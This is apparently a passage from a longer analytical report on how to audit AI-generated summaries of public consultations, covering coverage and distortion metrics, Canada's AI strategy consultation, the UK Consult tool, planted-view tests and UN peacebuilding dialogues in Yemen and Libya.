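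The largest gap in the evidence is that no participant has confirmed the estimated utilities. De and colleagues used past deliberations, so they could not ask participants whether the chosen questions served them. They suggest asking during a live event. Participants could rate the questions on the slate and a few that the moderator left out, and the organiser could use the same algorithm to calculate the JR value from those ratings. If the ratings revealed an overlooked group that the embeddings had missed, the organiser could still add its question before the panel ended.

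## Coverage: measuring which submissions a summary comes close to

De and colleagues could audit a slate question by question. Most governments publish prose summaries instead, and participants don't vote on these or on one another's submissions. An auditor with only the submissions and the summary can still measure coverage, which is how close a submission's meaning is to the nearest part of the summary.

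*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used coverage to audit Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. The paper's first version, from April 2026, found that the official summaries did worse than randomly chosen submissions. The revised version found that they did better than random text of the same length. Both results can be true because the two versions used different baselines.

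### Three submissions and two sentences

Mahajan turns every submission and every summary sentence into an embedding. A participant's coverage is the highest cosine similarity between their submission, e_i, and any sentence of the summary, s_j:

c(i) = the largest value of cos(e_i, s_j) over all sentences j

The three comments about the market street from earlier had the embeddings (3, 4) for disabled drivers, (4, 3) for delivery vans and (4, −3) for cleaner air. A summary of them might have two sentences, "Residents want cleaner air" at (24, −7) and "Shops need deliveries" at (24, 7).

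| Submission | Similarity to "cleaner air" | Similarity to "deliveries" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let disabled drivers in" | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Let delivery vans in" | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "We need cleaner air" | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The comment about disabled drivers gets its 0.80 from a sentence about deliveries, although the summary never mentions disabled drivers.

Mahajan counts a participant as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. Here the average is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the cut-off is about 0.83. The comment about disabled drivers falls below it.

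### Matching everyone, and counting concepts

Under this definition, one sentence can cover any number of people. To prevent this, Mahajan also calculates a Wasserstein distance, the measure behind Huang and colleagues' Ratio Fairness. Here every summary sentence must take an equal share of the submissions, and each match costs the squared distance between the two embeddings. (For embeddings scaled to a magnitude of 1, this is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.)

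In the example, each sentence must be matched with one and a half submissions. Two submissions are closest to the sentence about deliveries, so half of one has to be matched with the sentence about air instead. Moving half of the comment about delivery vans adds the least distance, and the average distance rises from 0.22 to 0.33.

This calculation resembles balanced justified representation (BJR), but it can work against small groups. If a six-sentence summary gives one sentence to a view that 2% of participants hold, the calculation must still assign a sixth of all participants to that sentence. Most of them hold other views, so replacing the sentence with a repeat of a popular point could improve the score.

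The third measure compares concepts in both directions. Recall is the share of the participants' concepts that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's concepts that appear in the submissions. Suppose the residents raise clean air, safe crossings, deliveries, disabled parking, bins and bus fares, and the summary mentions clean air, deliveries and a free shuttle bus. Recall is two out of six, or 33%, and precision is two out of three, or 67%. Low recall suggests that the summary leaves out concepts the participants raised, while low precision suggests that it invents some, such as the shuttle bus.

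### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

Canada's federal government held the consultation in October 2025. By Mahajan's count, 11,383 people took part. They gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average participant answered fewer than six. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, published its summary in February 2026.

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how the department used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90% of answers in the right category, which would allow about 6,500 to be miscategorized. The department took some of the published text directly from the models' output.

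ISED writes that human review ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives". It also took outside advice on how its expert task force's reports could help find "meaningful minority opinions". The task force's members came mostly from business and universities, so its reports were probably a poor guide to the views of people who wanted less AI.

The published summary gives no figures for how many people held each view. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, tried to supply some by counting keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts don't measure opinions, because someone who wrote that worries about AI ethics were overblown would count towards the harms.

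In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an opinion piece for the same site, Attard-Frost objects that the department did not disclose its prompts, thresholds or human review procedures, and that the summary turns real disagreement into "a false consensus". Other critics found that the department had softened its experts' reports. However, ISED did publish the participants' answers, which made it possible for an outsider to audit the summary.

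### The April audit

Mahajan examined two of the eight topics, education and public trust, whose official summaries are six sentences each. After filtering, 2,496 submissions remained on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 submissions came from 2,861 people, about a quarter of everyone who took part, because 2,392 people answered on both topics. The April abstract mistakenly lists 5,253 as the number of respondents.

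The filters removed some of the submissions that an audit of exclusion ought to check. They dropped 71 French-language submissions on education and 83 on trust. They also dropped 91 submissions of fewer than five words on each topic, a limit that would exclude an objection such as "No AI in schools". Mahajan was more careful with the relevance filter, and instructed the model that judged borderline cases to keep submissions opposing AI if they engaged with the question.

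The audit then compared each summary with 2,000 random sets of six submissions, treating each submission as one sentence of a summary. Average coverage was 9.1% lower under the official summary than under the random sets for education, and 8.0% lower for trust. The share of participants below the cut-off was 16.9% for education and 15.3% for trust.

Mahajan also used the submissions' embeddings to group them by meaning into nine clusters on education and seven on trust. In a cluster of submissions critical of educational technology, 78.6% of participants fell below the cut-off, as did 88.1% in a cluster expressing distrust of AI oversight. In some clusters expressing support for the policy, almost nobody fell below the cut-off.

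### A change of baseline

The random sets had an unfair advantage. Participants could answer up to three questions on each topic, and Mahajan joined each participant's answers into one text, so a single "sentence" could be several paragraphs long and touch on schools, jobs and privacy. That made it fairly close to many other submissions. Participants were also answering the same questions, often in the same words, while a summary sentence has to compress many people's answers into official prose.

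A summary made of six whole submissions would usually be much longer than the official one. In the April result, therefore, a much longer text came closer to people's submissions, as one would expect even if the official summary were excellent.

The revised abstract, which The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, reproduces, uses random text of exactly the summary's length instead.

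| | April version | Revised abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Six whole submissions, chosen at random | Random text of exactly the same length |
| Average coverage of the official summaries | 9.1% and 8.0% lower | Higher, but statistical significance depends on the embedding model |
| Where coverage is lowest | Clusters critical of AI | Regions critical of educational technology or distrustful of technology and oversight |
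| Claim about participants | 16.9% and 15.3% "effectively excluded" | Some submissions reflected more closely than others |

The revision removes the most striking claim, that the government would have done better to publish six randomly chosen submissions, but it doesn't show that the summaries were good. Summaries produced with four language models and several rounds of human review should easily beat randomly chosen text, so it is not reassuring that their advantage is statistically significant only with some embedding models.

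Length affects coverage scores in other audits too. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reviews of scientific papers, measures the share of a human reviewer's points that also appear in a model's review. Recall was 0.89 for a paper's strengths and 0.79 for its weaknesses. *PRAIB* attributes the difference partly to volume, because every model listed more strengths than the human reviewers did, and a longer list has more chances to match.

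### A cut-off that always finds someone

In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average. Mahajan's figures of 16.9% and 15.3% are therefore close to what almost any summary would produce. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would still count as excluded.

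The market street example shows that the cut-off depends little on the quality of the summary. If two of three submissions have equal coverage and the third has less, the third always falls below the cut-off, whether it scores 0.80 or 0.93.

In a bell curve, 2.3% of people fall more than two standard deviations below the average. Mahajan found 1.6% that far below on education, which is unremarkable, but 4.6% on trust, or about 127 people instead of the expected 63. A small group may have been unusually far from anything in the trust summary.

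A fixed cut-off would be more useful. To set one, an organiser could have people read a sample of submissions beside the summary and mark whether each view appears in it. The cut-off would be the coverage score below which a view is usually missing. The share of participants below that score would then fall if the summary improved.

### Short summaries and lost concepts

The April version also reports that the education summary kept only 13.2% of the participants' concepts (recall), although 76.7% of the summary's own concepts appeared in the submissions (precision). For the trust summary, recall was 18.2% and precision was 83.3%. Mahajan calls this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and argues that a fair summary would have roughly equal recall and precision.

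A large gap between precision and recall does not show that a summary is dishonest, because a short text must leave out most concepts. Software extracted 2,272 distinct key phrases from the education submissions and 30 from the summary. If all 30 had come straight from participants and each had matched one phrase, precision would have been 100% and recall 1.3%, a wider gap than the real summary's.

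The reported recall of 13.2% means that about 300 of the participants' phrases matched one of at most 30 phrases in the summary. Each summary phrase must have matched many variants, so the figure depends heavily on how loosely the software matched phrases.

Recall could still be informative if an auditor compared two summaries of equal length. Reporting it twice would also help, once with every concept counted equally and once with each weighted by the number of people who raised it. The unweighted figure gives one person's remark the same weight as a demand from 500 people, so it is sensitive to rare views but also to odd phrasing.

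### Whether the summaries left out the critics

Low coverage remained concentrated among critics when the baseline changed. The relative cut-off does not undermine this finding either, because it fixes roughly how many people count as excluded, but not who they are. If coverage were unrelated to opinion, about 16% of each cluster would fall below the cut-off, far less than 78.6% or 88.1%.

Exclusions were likely to be somewhat concentrated, because Mahajan formed the clusters from the same embeddings used to measure coverage. Six sentences can't be equally close to nine clusters, and any cluster they miss will have a high exclusion rate. On both topics, the missed clusters were the critical ones, which is more telling than the concentration itself.

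The summaries themselves support this for education. The official text first states that respondents "had a clear view" in favour of broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise, then recommends AI education from kindergarten to university. It mentions concerns about jobs, the environment and "cognitive dependency", but its six sentences omit the view that schools should use less of this technology or none at all.

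The trust summary represents critics better. Its last sentence reports that many participants expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation. That sentence's average similarity to the ten submissions nearest to it was 0.69, the second-highest of the six. But the summary has no sentence for people who don't trust the regulators, who are a different group from those who want strict regulation.

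The audit did not include a separate passage near the end of the online consultation's results, which reports that critics warned of "ethical, environmental and social harms". An official who read the whole report would know that there were critics, but not that some of them rejected educational technology.

It isn't clear whether there were enough of these critics to have a claim under justified representation (JR). With six sentences, the quota is 416 people on education and about 460 on trust. Only about 420 people on each topic fell below Mahajan's cut-off, so the cluster critical of educational technology had at most about 540 members, and the one that distrusted oversight had at most 480. Both were probably smaller, because the low scorers also included people from other clusters. Members of a cluster also may not all agree on any one statement, as JR would require.

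### Who writes in a way that scores well

Answer length also affected coverage scores. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimates that participants with the shortest fifth of answers scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in coverage, since a brief answer gives a summariser less to use. But the embedding of a three-sentence answer may also be less similar to the summary's than the embedding of a long answer that makes the same point among several others.

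Submissions with more words such as "must" and "essential" scored about 0.02 higher on both topics, although Mahajan's discussion suggests that people who write directly are at a disadvantage. Hedged submissions did not score lower than others, so coverage doesn't appear to penalise expressions of doubt, though DeliberationJudge may.

Of the people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the cut-off both times, when about 54 would be expected to if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan takes this as a sign that summaries may overlook the same people whatever the subject. Some of the overlap may arise simply because people who reject AI in schools often distrust it elsewhere too.

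None of these figures cover people who made no submission. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that a short deadline favours people with time and resources.

### Similar embeddings and opposite opinions

"Let delivery vans in" and "Keep delivery vans out" share a subject and half their words, so their embeddings may be close together. If a summary contained only the second sentence, a trader who wrote the first could have high coverage even though the summary left out their view completely.

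Coverage can also give false alarms. In Mahajan's example, a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and a summary turns this into "concerns about job displacement". The participant's coverage would be moderate, even though the summary includes a milder version of the view. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a view was excluded.

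The audit offers a little evidence on how often a summary sentence is close to submissions without agreeing with them. For each education sentence, GPT-4o-mini compared the summary's stance with that of the ten nearest submissions. It classified one sentence as in line with them, four as softer or more abstract, and one as the reverse. The reversal is debatable. The summary puts critical thinking above narrow technical training, while the nearest participants wanted critical thinking to replace training focused on AI, so "weakened" might be a better description.

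Six sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate. The model gave fairly consistent answers over five runs on education, but that doesn't show they were right. On trust, its answers varied too much for Mahajan to use. The Quora test in De and colleagues' audit doesn't settle the matter either, because it didn't test opposed opinions.

An organiser can run a more direct test on their own data by writing the opposite of each summary sentence, such as "Respondents urged Canada not to adopt a national AI literacy strategy", and recalculating everyone's coverage. If supporters' scores barely fall and critics' scores barely rise, the embeddings are measuring the subject and not the opinion. Mahajan suggests adding measures based on entailment, meaning whether one text implies another. Li and colleagues' Equal Coverage already works similarly, by estimating whether a submission supports a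 summary sentence.

Low similarity is equally weak evidence that drafters invented something. The education sentence about equitable access had the lowest average similarity to its nearest submissions, 0.49, and Mahajan describes sentences like it as editorial additions. But one of the three education questions asked how Canada could ensure "equitable access to AI literacy". Participants could have suggested libraries, free courses or rural internet without using the phrase.

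### From a score to the submissions themselves

Different embedding models agree more about which groups are covered worst than about which individuals are excluded. Mahajan repeated the audit with two other models, and the same clusters came out worst. The models agreed on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases, but two models that each flagged 16% of people as excluded at random would agree 73% of the time. If each model flags 16%, only about 57% to 72% of the people flagged by one are also flagged by another.

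The Co-creation Provenance Lab, the free tool that accompanies the audit, can generate a page where participants check whether the summary represented them. A problem with this page is that many of the people with low scores would get a different answer with a different embedding model.

The scores are more useful for deciding which submissions to read. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) presents a tool that places documents and summary sentences on one map. In its example of 60 documents, the summary sentences gather around a business topic and leave a large science-related cluster unconnected. A reviewer can see that the unconnected documents form a group and open them to find out what they have in common.

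### A fairer benchmark of equal length

The revised version of the Canadian audit also compares the official summaries with the best that participants' own words could do in the same space. This benchmark is an extractive summary of equal length, chosen for its coverage. Mahajan selected and tested the extracts by cross-fitting, which generally works like this:

1. Divide the submissions at random into two halves.
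2. From the first half, select passages that give that half the highest coverage without exceeding the official summary's length.
3. Measure how well the extract and the official summary cover the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

The extract is scored on people whose submissions were not used to choose it, so it can't do well merely by quoting them. The equal length removes the advantage that whole submissions had in April. The benchmark is also more useful than a comparison with random text, because a summary can beat chance and still fall far short of what was possible.

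The extracts had higher coverage than the official summaries, both on average and for the people with the lowest coverage, so brevity alone doesn't explain the poor scores. The revised abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, which an organiser would need to know before deciding whether a rewrite was worthwhile.

The comparison still favours the extracts in at least two ways. Mahajan chose them to score well on coverage, while the department's staff were trying to write something readable. Participants also write in a similar style to one another, which may raise the extracts' similarity scores without adding any views. An auditor could reduce this second advantage by having a model rewrite the extract in official prose, at the same length, before scoring it.

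Even without the scores, an official can compare the extract with the draft summary to find positions that appear in only one. If the extract includes "Keep AI out of the classroom" and the draft has nothing like it, the official has found an omission and can search the submissions to see how many people share that view.

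## Distortion: views that are mentioned but altered

A summary can mention a view but still give an official the wrong idea of it, and a coverage score may not show the distortion. The plan to close the market street can illustrate the main kinds.

| Change | What participants wrote | Wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Softened | "The closure will bankrupt my bakery." | "A trader mentioned possible effects on business." |
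| Merged with a milder view | "No closure without disabled parking." | "Residents wanted good access for everyone." |
| Stripped of its reason | "I'm against this because fire engines have no other route." | "One resident opposed the closure." |
| Reversed | "Keep delivery vans out before nine." | "Residents wanted deliveries before nine." |
| Attributed to the wrong group | Disabled drivers asked for parking. | "Shopkeepers asked for disabled parking." |
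| Given the wrong weight | Twelve of 100 people asked for disabled parking. | "Most residents asked for disabled parking." |

Leaving out the reason for a view can do as much damage as reversing the view. An official who reads only that one resident opposed the closure will probably weigh that person's view against those of the 90 who supported it, even though the resident's omitted point about fire engines could stop the plan. Vague words for numbers are also a problem because they are hard to prove wrong, as "some residents" is accurate whether two people held the view or 45 did.

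Official guidance can encourage such words. The Department for Transport advises its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to reply and because the analysis contains errors. These are good reasons not to present the figure as public opinion. But "about 470 of the 1,000 participants" describes only the people who replied, and it is much more informative to an official.

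### What Imbue found in comments on AI policy

In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The AI company Imbue analysed the replies from individuals, mainly with GPT-4. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* reports that the team first asked language models to summarise the comments. The summaries "often hid important content" and misstated people's concerns, so the team abandoned them. This is a useful warning, but Imbue gives no error rate and the models are now old.

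Instead, the team asked the model 15 yes/no questions about each of 1,198 submissions, such as whether the author was worried about losing privacy. This made errors easier to find, but the answers didn't record how strongly each view was held, so a passing worry about work counted the same as a fear of losing one's livelihood. Imbue had tried a five-point scale and found the answers unreliable, partly because nobody could define "some concern".

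Imbue's *The need for trust* may have added its own distortion. It states that two thirds of the comments describe a harm that a group "has experienced due to AI", but the model was asked only whether the commenter described harm to a specific group. Someone who feared that illustrators would lose work next year could have counted as a "yes", in which case the article reported a feared harm as one that had already happened.

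Omitting a single word can also change a position. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* found that 20 companies used the term "risk-based" regulation, which usually means rules built around impact assessments and companies' internal controls. Nineteen favoured it, but Imbue objected because it wanted companies to be responsible for the consequences of what they build. A summary that said "Companies called for AI regulation" would leave out both the kind of regulation the 19 wanted and Imbue's objection to it.

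### Canada's expert reports

For its consultation on AI strategy, the Canadian government summarised the public's answers alongside 32 reports from a group of 28 experts. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist compared the reports with the official summary and found that the summary consistently softened the experts' advice.

Many of the experts argued that Canada is good at AI research but bad at turning it into successful companies. The summary presented the policy goals as parallel priorities, which gave that criticism less weight. Some experts blamed slow government procurement and delayed funding decisions, and some thought that reliance on grants had become counterproductive. According to Geist, the summary did not address the possibility that Canada's slowness was already hurting it, or the argument about grants.

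Regulation is the clearest example of a summary obscuring a disagreement. Nearly all the experts thought that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. Some therefore wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that the summary treated trust as a settled goal and largely left out the dispute over how to achieve it. An official reading it could easily conclude that the experts also agreed on regulation.

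Geist's comparison relies partly on other AI summaries, because he uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. A model asked for disagreements may exaggerate them. He also doesn't count the experts on each side. But his examples are specific enough to check against the published reports, and one person could read all 32.

It is also unclear whether the models or the staff softened the views, because, as Attard-Frost notes, human reviewers "validated and refined" the models' analysis. Publishing the models' drafts beside the final text would show where each change came from.

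### How Consult assigns views to themes

Distortion can begin before anyone writes a summary, when software sorts responses into themes. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the British government's tool, describes a series of prompts to language models. The models first judge whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal, then generate a list of themes. Officials edit the list before the models match responses to it.

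To measure agreement with human reviewers, the Incubator for AI calculates an F1 score for each response and averages the results:

F1 = 2 × themes in common / (themes from Consult + themes from the reviewer)

If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.76 in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures and 0.816 in a larger one on disability benefits.

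Neither evaluation reports a separate score for rare themes, but the Scottish evaluation gives enough detail to calculate such a score for one question. It lists how often Consult and the reviewers used each of ten themes, and how many assignments the reviewers added and removed.

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count | Assigned by both | Share of the reviewers' assignments that Consult found |
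|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 234 | 94% |
| B | 277 | 329 | 259 | 79% |
| H | 11 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| I | 16 | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Consult found only half of the responses on theme J, the rarest. It did well on theme H, which was nearly as rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. The numbers are also too small to support a general rule. The Incubator's main check on the overall findings, which compares the order of the themes, could not have detected the problem because theme J came last in both lists.

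The most common theme also differed, with A first in Consult's count and B first in the reviewers'. The Incubator describes the top three themes as unchanged, which is true only if their order is ignored. A summary that called A the most common reason would have been wrong by the reviewers' count.

Consult also recorded some responses without their reasons. Reviewers added the label "Other", meaning a reason outside the listed themes, to 14% of responses. In about a third of those cases, roughly 240 responses, they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", apparently because they saw a reason where Consult had recorded none. Some of these may be the reviewers' mistakes, since they admitted to using "Other" when they had forgotten an existing theme. They also used it for negative responses they couldn't otherwise categorise.

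The reviewers later reflected that most of the missing themes had appeared in Consult's original long list and had disappeared when the list was shortened. They also split a theme covering all "protected characteristics", the legal term for traits such as disability and race, into a separate theme for each characteristic. An organiser should keep the long list and check rare themes against it before deleting or merging any.

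The Department for Transport's tool keeps a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights", and officials reviewed that list in live use. But when a researcher checked how the tool had then assigned themes to responses about driving-test bookings, they checked only the main themes.

### A theme raised by 2% of participants

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation, and each response belongs to exactly one of ten themes. Twenty people, or 2%, would accept a street closure only if disabled parking is provided. The software puts all 20 of their responses under "general accessibility" and sorts every other response correctly.

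| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.98 |
| Agreement over all 10,000 yes/no decisions (ten themes for each response) | 99.6% |
| Agreement on the disabled-parking theme | 98% |
| Share of the 20 responses correctly assigned | 0% |

The third result is high because the software correctly classifies 980 people as not having raised the theme. The average F1 score is high because the other 20 people make up only 2% of the average. Even in a less accurate system, correcting every error the software made on their responses could raise the average by at most 0.02. For the benefits consultation, the average would rise from 0.816 to at most 0.836, which few people would notice.

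The Department for Transport's results show how much correct absences can inflate a tool's agreement score. On ten questions, its tool agreed with human analysts on 92% of decisions. When the department gave equal weight to the presence and absence of a theme, agreement fell to 72%. Together, these figures imply that the tool agreed with analysts in only about 44% to 52% of cases where a theme was present.

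Random checks are also too small to help with rare themes. The department's live checks covered 100 to 120 responses per question, so they would include only about two people from a 2% group. A better check would include every response assigned to the rare theme, plus a sample from the themes that might wrongly include some of its responses.

### Tracing claims to their sources

To trace a summary's claims, a reviewer should find the submissions behind each sentence and check whether the position, reason, conditions, strength and group are the same. Mahajan had a model do a simple version of this check on the Canadian education summary.

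A verbatim quote helps only if it is complete. "Close the street" is an exact quote from "Close the street, but my mother must still be able to park there", but it leaves out the condition. The reviewer therefore needs the whole submission.

A model's own explanations are an unreliable check for distortion. Users of the Department for Transport's tool liked being able to trace final themes back to earlier ones and read a comment justifying each merger. But when Imbue asked models to explain their reasoning before answering, the models sometimes cited evidence that was not in the submission. The explanations also made the answers less accurate, because the models reported more concerns that nobody had raised.

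### Asking participants whether the summary is accurate

Participants know what they meant, so they can notice when a summary drops a condition or changes the tone in a way that a reviewer would miss. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to contest an AI summary that represents them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that lets participants do this during a meeting. They record small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes and analyses the recordings while everyone is still in the room, so that participants can challenge and correct the interpretation.

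When participants check a summary, the organiser should ask "Does this describe what you told us?" rather than "Do you agree with this statement?", which measures support. A disabled driver might agree with "Residents wanted good access for everyone" even though the statement leaves out their demand for parking. The organiser should then ask whether the reason or any condition is missing. The answers should be reported separately for people who raised each rare view, since 20 dissatisfied people would hardly affect an average over 1,000.

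The votes that Konya and colleagues collected measured agreement, and the raters in DeliberationBank had not contributed to the summaries, so neither the votes nor the ratings are quite this test.

### Planting a known view

An organiser can also test a system by adding a view and seeing what happens to it. For the market street, the test could work like this:

1. Take 1,000 real submissions and remove any that mention disabled parking.
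2. Have several people write short comments that accept the closure only with disabled parking, each in their own words.
3. Replace 5 random submissions with these comments and generate 20 summaries, shuffling the order each time.
4. Repeat with 10, 20, 40 and 80 planted comments.
5. For each summary, record whether the view is missing, present without its condition, or intact.

The results would show two thresholds, one where the system starts to mention the view and one where it starts to state it correctly. The second matters more to disabled drivers. If a system usually mentions "accessibility" with 10 comments but needs 80 to include the condition, a test that checked only for mentions would make it seem eight times as sensitive as it is.

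Checking 20 summaries is enough to find a common failure but not to rule out an occasional one. Even if all 20 state the view correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

People should write the planted comments, because model-written ones may be too easy to find. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which 20 language models found between 46% and 80% of the themes that humans had identified in survey answers. The models did much better on answers that a language model had written.

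The evaluations of Consult and of the Department for Transport's tool did not include a planted-view test. The most similar method, from Karkehabadi and colleagues, substitutes facts in a source to test a finished summary, whereas planting comments tests the whole system, including the filters and the list of themes.

Organisers should repeat these tests once a system is in regular use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that a British tool for summarising asylum cases had a higher error rate in live checks than in its pilot. Government experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Asylum cases differ from consultations, but a pilot can be unrepresentative in either setting.

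### Whether people do better

People distort views too, and they often disagree about which themes a response contains. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to only 62% of responses. It would be unfair to demand perfect agreement from software, but several comparisons that favour software are also unfair.

The Incubator for AI reports that Consult agreed with a reviewer on benefits responses (0.816) more than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.710). But every reviewer started with Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with, so the first comparison includes one person's changes and the second includes two people's. Officials had also given more feedback on the themes before the first comparison.

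Responses from a campaign website about the same benefits give a closer comparison, because Consult's scores and the reviewers' came from the same stage of the review. Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. Consult's score rose to 0.86 in the next stage, which used one reviewer per response. The scores don't show whether this rise came from better themes or from reviewers accepting more of Consult's suggestions.

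The Department for Transport reports that its tool scored 0.93 when people corrected its labels and 0.75 when they worked without seeing them, which suggests that seeing the labels raises the score. The two tests used different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

The most useful comparisons are those where people and software worked independently. On eight questions, the department compared its tool with three trained crowdworkers, using kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance. On every question, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. On a question that two of the department's own researchers had analysed, the tool agreed with them less (0.60) than they agreed with each other (0.77). That result comes from only 50 responses, and the researchers had developed the themes together, which probably helped them agree.

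Even the 0.75 is a generous estimate of how well the whole process works, because people had supplied the themes. In the study by Francis and colleagues, models had to find the themes as well as assign responses to them, and the best score was 0.45. That study used older models, but a newer model also can't assign a response to a theme it has failed to identify.

Imbue compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 18 submissions that its team had labelled carefully. GPT-4 was slightly closer to the team's answers, and both tended to report concerns that the author hadn't expressed. The test was too easy for both, because Imbue had adjusted its prompts using the same 18 submissions and excluded workers whose answers differed too much from the team's.

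These studies compare labels, so they can't show whether a person or a model would describe a rare view more faithfully. To find out, an organiser could give the same submissions to an official and a model, have each write a summary of the same length, and ask participants to rate both without knowing who wrote which. Adding the same rare comments to both sets would show whether the official also leaves out a condition until it appears 80 times.

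## Peacebuilding consultations: representation between unequal and divided groups

In early 2025, the Finnish peacemaking organisation CMI asked 150 young Yemenis about a plan for a federal, democratic Yemen. Kufus (2026) reports in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* that 77% viewed it favourably and 8.7%, or about 13 people, were mostly negative. Their main objection concerned whether the south should become independent. On a slate of five, a group would need 30 people to claim a place, so these 13 would not qualify. But southern secessionists were among the forces dividing the country, and a peace plan that ignored them could fail however popular it was with everyone else.

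Weighing views by how many people hold them works best when everyone affected can take part and speak freely, and when the losing side will accept the result. In a war, one side may be outnumbered because its people have fled, or absent because they have no internet or fear reprisals. A settlement may also need the consent of each side, which a majority of all participants can't give.

### Eighty people from one district and twenty from another

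Suppose a town is recovering from fighting between two districts, Hill and River. A consultation attracts 80 people from Hill and 20 from River, and each person supports exactly one statement. The Hill residents split evenly among five statements, such as "Reopen the main road", so each statement has 16 supporters. In River, 12 people want displaced families to return and eight want detainees released.

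With one slate of five, greedy approval voting picks the five Hill statements. This satisfies justified representation (JR), because the quota is 20 and no omitted statement has more than 12 supporters, but the River side of the conflict has no statement on the slate. An overall quota protects River, the smaller district, only if all 20 of its residents support the same statement.

The organiser could instead reserve places for each district or give each district its own slate. This table shows the result if greedy approval voting then fills the places.

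| Arrangement | Quota in Hill | Quota in River | Hill residents with a statement | River residents with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slate of five | 20 (overall) | 20 (overall) | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Four places for Hill, one for River | 20 | 20 | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Three places for Hill, two for River | 26.7 | 10 | 48 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Separate slates of up to five | 16 | 4 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

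Reserving one place for River lowers the total number of people with a statement from 80 to 76, and reserving two lowers it to 68. An organiser who wants to represent as many people as possible would keep the single slate, but a mediator who needs River's signature would probably accept the loss. Separate slates avoid the trade-off, but the summary then has seven statements.

Separate guarantees also require someone to decide what the sides are and record who belongs to each. They can't make up for people who don't take part. If fear keeps 15 of the River residents away, the other five will choose the district's statements, and nobody will know whether the 15 would have agreed.

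Levels of support also need to be separated by group. If 76 Hill residents and two River residents want an election this summer, 78% of all participants are in favour, but only 10% of River participants are.

### The United Nations dialogues in Yemen and Libya

In June 2020, over 500 Yemenis used Remesh to join an online consultation with the UN envoy's office (OSESGY). Konya and colleagues explain that the software combines real and predicted votes with the personal details people enter on joining to estimate agreement within each segment, such as women or residents of one region. The moderator sees the results live and can add questions.

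According to OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020), partner organisations found participants through political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society. Of the participants, 30% to 35% were women and 57% lived in Yemen, mostly in three cities. The office reported that 95% thought a nationwide ceasefire was necessary for an effective response to COVID-19, 99% considered paying civil servants' salaries important and urgent, and 85% thought the same about resuming peace talks.

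The announcement doesn't break these figures down by region, party or sex, although the software could have done so. The 15% who did not agree about the talks were at least 75 people. They could be a serious obstacle for a mediator if most belonged to one party, but might matter little if they came from many groups.

In interviews for OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, two participants praised the anonymity but described technical problems. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet. Muna Luqman, co-founder of a women's network, thought the participants were very representative, but she couldn't answer most of the open questions before the next one appeared. She had less trouble with closed questions. This is worrying because open questions let participants raise issues the mediator didn't think to ask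 about. People abroad may also have had faster connections, which would have given them more influence on the open answers.

The UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held a similar dialogue in October 2020 with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, two days before the youth part of the peace talks began. It reported that the "vast majority" saw no military solution. In January 2021, the mission's acting head, Stephanie Williams, questioned another 1,000 Libyans. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) lists results including 76% support for elections that December and 69% support for a unified interim government.

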